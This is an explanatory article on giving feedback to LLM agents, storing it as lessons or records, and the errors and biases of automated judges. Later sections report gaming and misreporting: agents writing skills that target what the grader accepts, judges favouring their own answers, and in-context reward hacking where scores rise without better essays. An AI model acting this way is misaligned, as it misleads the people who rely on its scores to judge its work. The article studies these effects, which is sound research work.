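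The researchers ran 17 combinations of a model and an agent program through the whole benchmark twice, once with a single submission per level and once with feedback and a resubmission. Sixteen of the 17 completed more levels in the second condition, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, rose from 42.2% of levels to 47.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, at 13.2 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw program fell by 1.3 points.

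These gains combine the effects of the feedback and the extra attempt, as the researchers acknowledge. Let S₁ be the completion rate with one submission and S₂ the rate with two submissions and category feedback. A third condition, which the benchmark doesn't include, would allow two submissions but return only a verdict after the first. If Sᵥ is the completion rate in that condition, the total gain is

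S₂ − S₁ = (S₂ − Sᵥ) + (Sᵥ − S₁).

The first bracket is the effect of naming the category, and the second is the effect of another try. We can't separate the two effects without Sᵥ. The median pass rate on the first level rose from 55.0% to 62.5%, but luck could explain a rise of this size. An agent that initially passed 55% of the tasks would also reach 62.5% if it passed one in six of the rest on a second try without useful feedback.

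The two conditions were also separate runs, so their results differ partly by chance. In both of its agent programs, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the first level on one fewer task with two submissions than with one. An extra submission can't turn a pass into a failure, so the first submissions must have gone worse in the two-submission runs. Agents also kept notes from one task to the next, so feedback on earlier tasks may have helped or hurt their work on later ones.

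Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, show that a comparison can mislead without the right control. GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% of the GPQA questions correctly, and accuracy rose to 87.4% when Gemini Flash reviewed and revised its answers. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered the questions alone and 90.4% when it "revised" a meaningless placeholder, so the first model's answers had not improved its accuracy. This experiment tested drafts, not critiques, but the same kind of control would work for feedback. One group of agents would receive the category and the other only the verdict, and both would get the same instruction to revise.

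### Rewriting the drug-trial critique

The heart-drug answer said that patients on the drug had a third fewer heart attacks than those on placebo. A judge without clear instructions might write a critique like this:

> You use the placebo comparison well, but the analysis lacks rigour. Consider the evidence more carefully and give a more balanced account of the results.

The model can't tell which sentence to change or what would count as rigorous. The critique given earlier, that the answer reported only the relative risk, at least identifies a fault, but it doesn't say what to report instead. This version does, and it also covers the missing uncertainty:

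> "A third fewer heart attacks" gives only the relative effect, which can make a tiny benefit sound large. Calculate the risk in each group and report the difference, in percentage points or as patients per 1,000. Add a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and make the conclusion no stronger than the interval supports. Keep the comparison with placebo. A reader should be able to tell how many heart attacks the drug prevented per 1,000 patients and how uncertain that number is.

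Each part of the critique has a purpose:

| Part of the critique | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Quotes "a third fewer heart attacks" | Shows where the problem is |
| Explains that a relative effect can exaggerate a tiny benefit | Gives a reason that also applies to other trials |
| Asks for the difference in either of two forms | Offers acceptable alternatives |
| Asks for an interval and a conclusion that fits it | Covers the remaining point in the rubric |
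| Keeps the comparison with placebo | Protects the points already earned |
| Describes what a reader should be able to tell | Lets the model check its revision |

The critique contains none of the figures in the reference answer. The model still has to calculate the two risks, their difference and the interval, then decide how strong the evidence is. If the exercise were meant to test whether the model would report an absolute effect without being told to, this critique would reveal too much and should end after its first sentence.

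The revised answer also needs checking against the critique. The instructions for human annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) distinguish revisions that ignore the feedback, follow only part of it, or follow it but break something else. For example, an answer that added the difference in risk without an interval would follow only part of this critique, while one that added both but no longer mentioned placebo would follow it but break something else.

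For the antidepressant trial, the critique reduces to a short lesson:

> Name the comparison group. Report the difference in risk between the groups with a 95% confidence interval, and draw no conclusion stronger than the interval supports.

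## Storing feedback and reusing it on later tasks

The lesson for the antidepressant trial is two sentences long, but the full record behind it is much longer, and a few thousand such records won't fit in a prompt. A system that collects feedback for months therefore has to decide what to keep, how to find it again and what to do with entries that turn out to be wrong. Stored feedback clearly helps when the same tasks are repeated. The gains are less reliable on new tasks that are only similar, and lessons have mostly done no better than the raw records they came from.

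### Raw records or lessons

Lessons are short and leave out details that could mislead the model on a new task. The best evidence for them comes from *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5-mini on up to 100 tasks from each of six coding benchmarks. For each task, the prompt included the three best-matching memory entries, drawn only from the other five benchmarks. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

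| What the memory contained | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3% |
| Raw commands and their results | 53.4% |
| Reusable sequences of steps | 53.8% |
| Summaries explaining the success or failure | 54.6% |
| General lessons | 56.0% |

More general memories helped more, but lessons beat raw commands by only about 13 tasks out of 490. The search method also differed, since the system looked up raw commands by the task description and all other memories by a plan that the model wrote first.

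The argument for storing raw records is that every rewrite loses information. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model went through the puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and updated a set of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

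The score fell from 100% partly because the test used puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes were lucky. In ten repeat runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, the model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. Luck in choosing the puzzles can't explain the drop between the first round and the tenth.

Stronger agents that managed their own memory also improved and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by the 400th step. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Choosing the peak after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates these declines, but DeepSeek's final score was also lower than its score without memory.

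According to Zhang and colleagues, one cause is that a rewritten lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies. Suppose the drug-trial lesson is shortened to "always report the difference in risk". This is good advice for a randomised trial but not for a case-control study, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include, so they can't calculate the absolute risk from the data.

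The two sets of results are compatible. Kim and colleagues wrote each lesson once and used it on a different benchmark, where old commands and file names rarely apply. Zhang and colleagues rewrote lessons many times and tested them on similar tasks, where such details can help. On tasks across simulated phone and computer apps, for instance, Qwen3.5 27B succeeded 66% of the time without memory, 73% with all the raw logs in its prompt, and 65% to 76% with lessons, depending on the method.

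A system can also keep both lessons and past records, as in ExpeL, a 2024 agent method that extracts lessons from training tasks and shows them alongside similar past records. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that keeping a lesson's source helps a model judge whether the lesson applies. The heart-drug record, for example, would show that the lesson came from a randomised trial.

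### Finding and maintaining entries

The simplest way to find an entry is to compare the new question with the stored ones and insert the closest matches automatically. This takes little computation and doesn't rely on the model to start a search, but similar questions don't always lead to similar mistakes, as Wu and colleagues found with CritICL. Retrieving more matches doesn't always help either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 86.0% of simulated household tasks with a limit of one retrieved record, 96.0% with a limit of five and 91.3% with a limit of ten.

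Alternatively, the model can search the stored feedback itself, as it did with Gallego's notes files. This lets it describe the problem in its own words and search again if something unexpected happens during the task. But it may not search at all, especially if it doesn't realise it is about to make a mistake.

The store also needs maintenance. Several failures may produce nearly the same lesson, and merging the duplicates saves space but hides how much evidence there was. ExpeL lets a model vote lessons up or down and removes any whose count reaches zero. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) instead counts how often the system derived a lesson independently, and keeps that count when lessons merge. This count is closer to evidence than a vote, which records a model's opinion of the lesson, provided the derivations really are independent.

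### Learning on the Job

The banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, which ran an agent through the same 97 tasks four times, measures how much different kinds of feedback are worth to a memory made of lessons. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up rules in about 700 policy documents and makes changes to a bank's database. A program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The memory starts empty, and the agent attempts every task once before beginning the second round. There were three conditions:

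- **No memory:** the agent can search the policy documents but keeps nothing between tasks.
- **Verdicts:** after each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and writes a lesson.
- **Corrections:** after a failure, the agent also receives the verified sequence of actions for that task, and a program shows how its own actions differed.

The table gives the success rate over all four rounds and the number of tasks solved, out of 97. The figures for the fourth round without memory come from the paper's task-by-task results.

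| Model and condition | Success rate | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 26 | 48 | 62 |

Verdicts raised Mistral's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections but only 5 with verdicts. Verdicts seem mainly to help an agent repeat a solution it has already found. After solving a task, Mistral solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts, compared with 65% with corrections and 61% without memory.

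Only the first round tested whether lessons helped with different tasks. By the end of that round, the memory held lessons from almost all the other tasks, yet the agents did about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule. Nearly all the gain came from repeating the same task, so the experiment provides little evidence of transfer.

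The agents struggled to use stored answers even when tasks were repeated. By the fourth round, they had received the verified solution after every failure, but Mistral still failed 74 of the 97 tasks and Claude failed 49. They may not have found the right lesson, or may have found it and then mishandled the conversation. The paper doesn't separate these causes.

The feedback was also free of errors, which feedback from customers or busy reviewers rarely is. The researchers ran each condition only once and did not test an agent that searched its raw transcripts instead of lessons. All three work for The Memory Company, which develops Spark, the memory system in the experiment. They released their data and code, so others can check the results.

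### Rules for writing lessons

The most reusable part of the study may be its instructions for writing lessons:

1. Write one main rule per task, in the form "WHEN this situation occurs, THEN take this action".
2. After a success, record the action that solved the problem, with the exact product names and amounts.
3. After a failure with only a verdict, record what to avoid, and don't guess the right action.
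4. After a correction, copy the action from the verified solution. A program rejects the rule if it leaves out a crucial value.
5. Replace customers' names and account numbers with placeholders, and give a reason only if something in the conversation supports it.
6. Never weaken a verified rule. If two similar situations require different actions, combine them into one rule with two branches.

The last instruction suits the two drug trials well. A single rule could cover both: WHEN the question is whether a treatment works, IF the whole confidence interval favours the treatment THEN report evidence of a benefit; IF the interval includes zero THEN report no clear benefit.

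The third instruction is risky because an agent that knows only that it failed can't tell which of its actions was wrong, so it may record a good one as something to avoid. For example, a model told only that its heart-drug answer failed could conclude that it shouldn't have mentioned the placebo group. The second and fourth instructions involve a different tradeoff, since exact values make a rule very useful if the same request comes back but much less useful for other requests.

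### Sharing lessons between models

Tablan and colleagues also froze the memory each model had built with corrections and gave it to the other model. Claude's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's memory. Mistral's rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude's memory, well above the 17.0% it achieved while building its own.

That last comparison is biased toward Claude's lessons, because Mistral received Claude's memory complete but had to start with an empty memory of its own. In its fourth round, with three rounds of its own lessons, Mistral solved 23.7% of the tasks. It still did about 5 points better with Claude's lessons, which could be due to better writing or to chance. The frozen memories also contained lessons from the test tasks themselves, so the experiment shows that lessons can transfer from one model to another, but not that they transfer to new tasks.

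### Experience on later, different tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience helps with new questions that share a hidden structure. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. The agent can run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. What it learns about the tables should help with later questions, although a redesign of the database halfway through makes some of that knowledge obsolete.

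The benchmark compares each system with the same system starting every question afresh. If r₁ is the average score with experience, r₀ the average without it and r_max the highest possible score, the gain is

(r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀).

On the database questions, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without experience and 0.551 with it. The highest possible score is 1, so the gain of 0.346 is about 44% of the possible 0.795.

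The next table shows the average gains across all six domains, an overall score that compares every system with the same baseline (GPT-5.4 without experience), and the cost of a full run. "Full history" means leaving the whole conversation in the prompt, including the feedback. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it goes. Mem0 automatically extracts and retrieves short memories, and ACE maintains a growing list of advice.

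| Model and memory | Gain | Overall score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history gave the best overall score for both models. Mem0 had the same gain with GPT-5.4, but from a lower starting point. These sequences have 12 to 120 questions, so most of the history may still fit in the prompt. The specialised systems might compare better over months of work.

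Scores were lower with experience than without it in 16 of the 36 results for poker, programming and clinical studies, although all twelve systems in the study gained from experience on database questions, sales forecasts and radio monitoring. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad scored 115 at poker, compared with 317 when it started afresh each time. The researchers ran each system only once without experience, so some of the smaller losses may be noise, but Sonnet's poker loss is too large to dismiss easily.

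In two of the domains with consistent gains, success depends mainly on remembering facts. In radio monitoring, for example, an agent must report every transmitter that uses a band of frequencies, including those that are silent during the current scan. A system with no memory can't do this, however well it reasons. The gains in these domains are real, but they don't show that past grading taught the model to write better answers.

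An agent that gets only a score may have to guess what it got wrong. In one case, after a sales forecast scored 0.945, the agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales for the next five years. That forecast scored 0.936. The agent then decided that it had underestimated demand for the same product, and predicted growth of about 16% a year. Each score covered 75 separate predictions, so the agent couldn't tell from it whether the bed frame forecast was too high or too low.

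### Skill libraries

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains five sequences of 100 tasks, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The researchers ordered the tasks so that later ones, though different, could reuse skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent receives test results or scores on the criteria, and may add to a library of skills, which are lessons written as short instruction files.

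With feedback and a skill library, agents did better than agents that started every task afresh in 13 of 15 combinations of a model and a subject. The average score rose by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then tested two models on three subjects with the same feedback and history but no skill library. On tasks where every version produced a valid answer, these were the average scores:

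| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every task afresh | 0.469 |
| History and feedback | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and skill library | 0.582 |

On average, the skill library added nothing to what the agent could learn from its history. It helped slightly on tasks that required an exact answer, but agents without one usually did better on open-ended tasks. Retrieving snippets of the history worked less well than keeping all of it. On the healthcare tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.422 without experience, 0.574 with retrieved snippets, 0.631 with a skill library and 0.658 with its history alone.

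Some of the improvement probably comes from learning what the evaluator accepts. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer healthcare tasks rose from 0.321 to 0.857, and feedback on other questions is unlikely to have taught it that much medicine. The skills the models wrote also suggest this. One by GPT-5.3-Codex says to match the style of number that the prompt or judge expects. One by Opus 4.7 says to create the output file before doing any lengthy research, and notes that a language model may be grading the answer against a rubric. Following format instructions is useful, but this kind of gain may disappear when the evaluator changes.

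GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex across the five subjects (384 versus 205), but it used them less often and a judge rated them lower. Many were too specific to the task that had prompted them.

### How stored errors reproduce

Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all in text simulations. Three models went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers then froze the memory and tested the models on different tasks. These are the average success rates, calculated over the nine combinations of a model and a benchmark:

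| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Raw records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

*More Memory, Worse Agents* reports that every kind of memory beat having none on average, but adding stored lessons to raw records lowered the success rate. The best system stored only records. For each new task, it either showed some of them directly or used them to write new lessons, which it deleted afterward. It chose between the two based on what had worked on similar tasks, which also contributed to its lead.

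A narrower comparison supports the idea that storing the lessons was harmful. The researchers tested a version of the best system that wrote the same kinds of lessons but kept them for later tasks. The original, which deleted its lessons after use, scored higher in all four comparisons, by 28.0 and 12.3 points with Llama 4 Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

The proposed explanation is that a bad lesson can produce others. Suppose a model stores the lesson "a drug works if fewer patients in its group had the bad outcome". It applies this lesson to the antidepressant trial and concludes that the new drug works. If the grader misses the mistake, the answer enters the store as a success. Later, the model reads that answer and several like it, and draws the same bad lesson from them. Deleting the original lesson then leaves the answers and the new lesson in place.

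Wang and colleagues divide this process into three steps. Let q be the probability that the records behind a new lesson include one produced with a bad lesson in the prompt, α the probability that the new lesson is then bad too, and η the probability that the system stores it. The chance of adding another bad lesson in this way is

qαη.

With q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.5, it is 0.1. A system can interrupt the process at any of the three steps by excluding suspect records, writing lessons more carefully or checking them before storing them.

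The evidence that errors spread like this is weak. The researchers labelled a lesson as bad if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on those where they didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a bad "parent" were more likely to be bad themselves. But agents might retrieve both parent and offspring mainly on hard tasks, in which case both could be labelled bad without causing any failures. The paper also doesn't report how many lessons were in each group.

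Stored lessons can also help. In a test on 30 tasks with the simulated apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on about 7 tasks with no lessons, 12 with correct lessons and 6 with deliberately wrong ones. Having GPT-5.5 check each lesson before storing it raised the lessons-only system's success rate on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the checked lessons to the system with temporary lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a check by a strong model doesn't guarantee that a lesson is worth keeping.

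The safest lessons to store are probably those that come directly from a verified solution, as in the banking experiment, because the model is less likely to draw the wrong conclusion. For other lessons, a system can keep the raw records and write the lessons when it needs them. Either way, each record should list the lessons that were in the prompt when the model answered. If a lesson turns out to be wrong, the system can then find the answers it may have influenced and recheck any lessons based on them. The list also helps prevent false confidence when the system merges lessons, because it shows when several answers followed the same lesson and so aren't independent evidence for it.

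## Guarding against errors and bias in the automated judge

Tracing a lesson back to its source record doesn't help if the grade in the record is wrong. A language model judge can approve a wrong answer, which the system then stores and presents as an example to follow. The model being graded can also learn to produce more of what the judge mistakenly rewards, without getting better at the task.

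A judge that can't see the trial data may give full marks to an answer claiming that the new antidepressant works, because the claim sounds plausible. If the model learns that including a confidence interval earns a point, it could earn that point with an invented interval.

### Wrong answers stored as successes

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own work and store the grades. Let r be the grade, from 0 to 1, and let U be the true value of the answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bias of a record is

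b = r − U.

A wrong answer graded 0.8 has a bias of 0.8. Such errors are common. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the team didn't use the same method for all three to determine which answers were wrong.

Inflated grades can make wrong answers easier to retrieve. In the paper's model of a system that favours high scores, the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score and T controls how strongly scores matter (the smaller T is, the more they do). Take a store with W wrong records and R right ones. If every right record scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0, wrong records make up this share of retrievals:

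W / (W + R e^(1/T)).

If the judge gives each wrong record a score of b instead, the share becomes

W e^(b/T) / (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T)).

With 20 wrong records, 80 right ones and T = 0.5, retrieval based on accurate scores returns a wrong record with probability 20 / (20 + 591), or 3.3%. With b = 0.8, the probability rises to 99 / (99 + 591), or 14.4%, which is still lower than the 20% it would be if retrieval ignored scores. The result also depends on how the errors are spread. If the judge gave full marks to 16 of the wrong records and zero to the other four, the average bias would still be 0.8, but the probability would be 17%.

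Many systems retrieve records by similarity alone, so scores don't affect which records are retrieved. Scores can still affect the weight τ(Q) that the model gives to a record with score Q. Raising a wrong record's score from 0 to b multiplies its influence by τ(b)/τ(0). If the model gives approved records three times the weight of rejected ones, a wrong approval triples the record's influence. In a system where scores affect both retrieval and weight, the two factors multiply, so the record's influence in the example above would increase by a factor of about 13.

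This probably understates the importance of the label, because the formula treats any use of a wrong record as harmful, but a mistake clearly marked as one can be a useful warning. When a judge approves the heart-drug answer, the model gets a bad example instead of that warning.

### Why a second judge may repeat the mistake

An obvious remedy is to have a stronger model check the grades. Let V be its grade and ν = V − U its error. If the system moves each stored grade a fraction α of the way towards V, the new bias is

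b′ = (1 − α)b + αν.

When both judges wrongly approve an answer to the same degree, ν = b and the bias stays the same for any value of α. A second judge can be more accurate overall without reducing the bias in these records.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several graders as a second check on 300 factual answers that Haiku had written and graded itself. Haiku had approved 144 of the answers, but only 15 of those were correct. The correlation between its grades and the truth was 0.22. For each second grader, the table shows how closely its errors matched Haiku's bias, how well its own grades tracked the truth, and how well the stored grades tracked the truth after correction.

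| Second grader | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's bias | Correlation of its grades with the truth | Corrected grades' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of all three | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Judge that looks up evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The largest model helped a little and the smallest made the grades worse. Averaging them didn't solve the problem either, because the two stronger judges tended to make the same mistakes. Looking up evidence worked far better than any of these.

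The questions were about facts, and a judge that lacks the relevant fact can only assess whether an answer sounds right. A stronger judge might help more with arithmetic, where it can calculate the answer itself. The second judge should have new information, because a larger model with only the question and the answer probably won't help much.

### Correcting grades on database queries

The same team then tested whether better grades lead to better answers. An agent worked through BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that each require writing a database query. Before each query, the agent saw the four most similar past questions, with its old answers and its own grades for them. It never learned whether those grades were right.

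The correction, called LUCID, changed only the grades. It used a program to mark down a past query for any of three reasons:

1. The query failed, timed out or gave different results when run twice.
2. It returned nothing although the question called for an answer.
3. It searched for a specific name or value that didn't appear in the question, which suggested that the agent had copied it from another record.

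The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result, with the questions in two different orders.

| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

Correcting the grades added 2.9 points on average, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in both orders. The agent retrieved records by similarity alone, so the correction must have changed how the agent used them.

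Flawed feedback still beat no feedback by 1.6 points, although the paper gives no confidence interval for this smaller gain. This is perhaps surprising, since the self-grader approved 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. The feedback may have helped because even a wrong query shows the agent which tables and columns a database contains.

The program missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all queries. The accuracy of the flags matters more than catching every error. If g is the gain from marking down a wrong record and h is the loss from marking down a right one, the correction helps on average when the share of flags that are correct exceeds h/(g + h). When g and h are equal, that threshold is 50%.

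The paper's claim that the errors compounded as the agent reused its records has less support. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved records was wrongly approved, and on 61% when all of them were. From these and similar figures, the team calculated that 45% of approved records would eventually be wrong, or 28% without the feedback loop. The observed figure was 42%. However, the 28% figure is based on a 32% failure rate, and the agent without memory failed on 47.6% of questions. If the grader had been equally lenient with that agent, about 43% of its approved answers would have been wrong without any loop. The 32% rate probably comes from easier questions, so the loop may not have made the store any worse on this benchmark.

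Similar checks would work for the drug trials. A program could recalculate the difference in risk from the figures in the question. It could also flag an answer about the antidepressant trial that mentions a placebo, because the question doesn't mention one and the word probably came from the heart-drug record.

### What the judge needs to see

Judges also make mistakes because they lack the material they need. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they don't contain the answer. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged that one of them contained a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

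Access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. In one comparison, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had to identify unsupported claims. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad items they flagged and the share of good items they passed, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In a related test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors they found with all of it.

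Feedback from a judge without this material can be worse than none. In one experiment, a model's answers met 84% of the constraints in their instructions, but only 70% after the model revised them using critiques from a judge that couldn't see the task. Simply asking the model to revise, with no critique, raised the score from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. Few real judges would lack the whole task, but a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints lowered the score nearly as much. Uninformed critiques also made answers worse on a question-answering task, though on arithmetic the drop was small enough to be noise.

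Kumar and colleagues measured only revision, so the size of the harm on later questions is unknown. The self-grades for database queries were poor but contained some information, and they came with past work the agent could reuse. By contrast, a critique based on guesswork is an instruction to change things that may already be right.

A reference answer alone can make an automated judge about as reliable as a full rubric does. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges. On twelve questions, it was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. Scores also rose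 by 7.4% of full marks without the official answer.

The detailed criteria therefore added almost nothing to reliability on these questions. More expensive judges didn't help either when they had the full rubric. Removing the official answer did little harm on a mathematics question that judges could solve themselves, and the most harm on questions they could only check against that answer.

These results measure agreement, and judges can agree on a wrong grade. Lin had no human graders but did include two useful controls. Blank answer sheets scored zero every time, and official answers submitted as student work averaged 99% of full marks. The essay results are weaker because judges gave all six writers nearly the same score with or without a rubric, which could mean that the essays were equally good or that the judges couldn't tell them apart.

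A single reference answer can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge of news summaries the source article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that point to a real error), but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. References did help on questions with one right answer. A judge of the drug-trial answers should therefore have the trial data and the correct figures, while a judge of film reviews may do better with criteria alone.

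### Good and bad criteria

Criteria help a judge only if they are good. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small judges choose the better of two responses to a request. The pairs were hard because the worse response had the more attractive style. The judges' underlying models wrote several rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated their quality. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric.

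| Rubric | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With a low-quality rubric, one judge did worse than random guessing, which would pick the better of the two responses half the time. The differences are probably exaggerated, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the better response from the worse one. Someone writing criteria for ungraded answers wouldn't know which response was better.

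Bad criteria could do more damage in a feedback record than in ordinary grading, because they would distort the scores of old answers and then appear in the prompt as instructions for new ones.

To guard against unhelpful rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara trained judges to decide whether a rubric was helpful and to grade without it if it wasn't. They also trained a model to write better rubrics. On the full benchmark, the combined method raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.8%, but Tulu 3's only from 64.9% to 65.6%. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a method for auditing the judge that a rubric produces and editing the rubric when the audit finds a fault.

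Rewriting a rubric may not help, however. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score. In a side project to improve a judge of code quality, four successive revisions of its instructions, most of them to the criteria, brought no improvement. A fifth revision kept the criteria the same but had the judge write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 23 to 28 of 54 code directories.

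The change takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying, but there is little evidence that it helps. The original instructions already produced 25 matches, each figure comes from a single run, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the directories.

### Judges that grade their own answers

In many feedback systems, the same model writes the answers and grades them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether clear criteria prevent a judge from favouring its own work. Twelve models judged one another's answers against criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code would pass a particular test. The judges had to decide without running the program.

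The measure of bias divides how often a judge passes its own answers on criteria they fail by how often it does this for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On the simpler instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and the bias was statistically significant for just two of the twelve judges.

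GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly and both error rates were low, so its ratio is less alarming than it sounds. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. When the team grouped answers by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest. "Preference" may not be the best word for this, because a model that misunderstands a programming problem while writing the code will probably misunderstand it again while judging. As with correlated errors in stored grades, the judge approves the same mistakes that the writer is likely to make.

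On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 rated itself about 4.6 points out of 100 too high relative to a panel of judges, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B rated itself almost 11 points too high, but some models showed no self-preference. The bias was stronger for criteria that deduct points and for topics such as communication. In the heart-drug rubric, it would be likely to affect the deduction for saying that the trial proves the drug works.

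A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it. A reference answer may also help. Lin found no sign that judges given the rubric favoured their own family. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own family's answers 87.4% of full marks and Sonnet 5's answers 88.6%, while Sonnet 5 gave the same two sets 86.1% and 86.4%. However, the study used answers from only one model in each family and was not designed to catch judges approving known errors.

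### Answers that drift towards the judge

The answers discussed so far did not depend on the judge's weaknesses. In a feedback loop, the model sees what the judge rewards and can adapt to it. This can lead to in-context reward hacking, where scores rise but the answers don't improve. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the same model as author and judge.

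The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and wrote a critique. The author then rewrote the essay, and the process continued for five rounds. Three kinds of grader used the same rubric:

- The judge in the loop saw one or three earlier rounds of drafts and feedback.
- A separate copy of the judge saw only the essay in front of it.
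- Human graders with a background in the humanities also saw one essay at a time, and never two versions of the same essay. Each essay had three of them.

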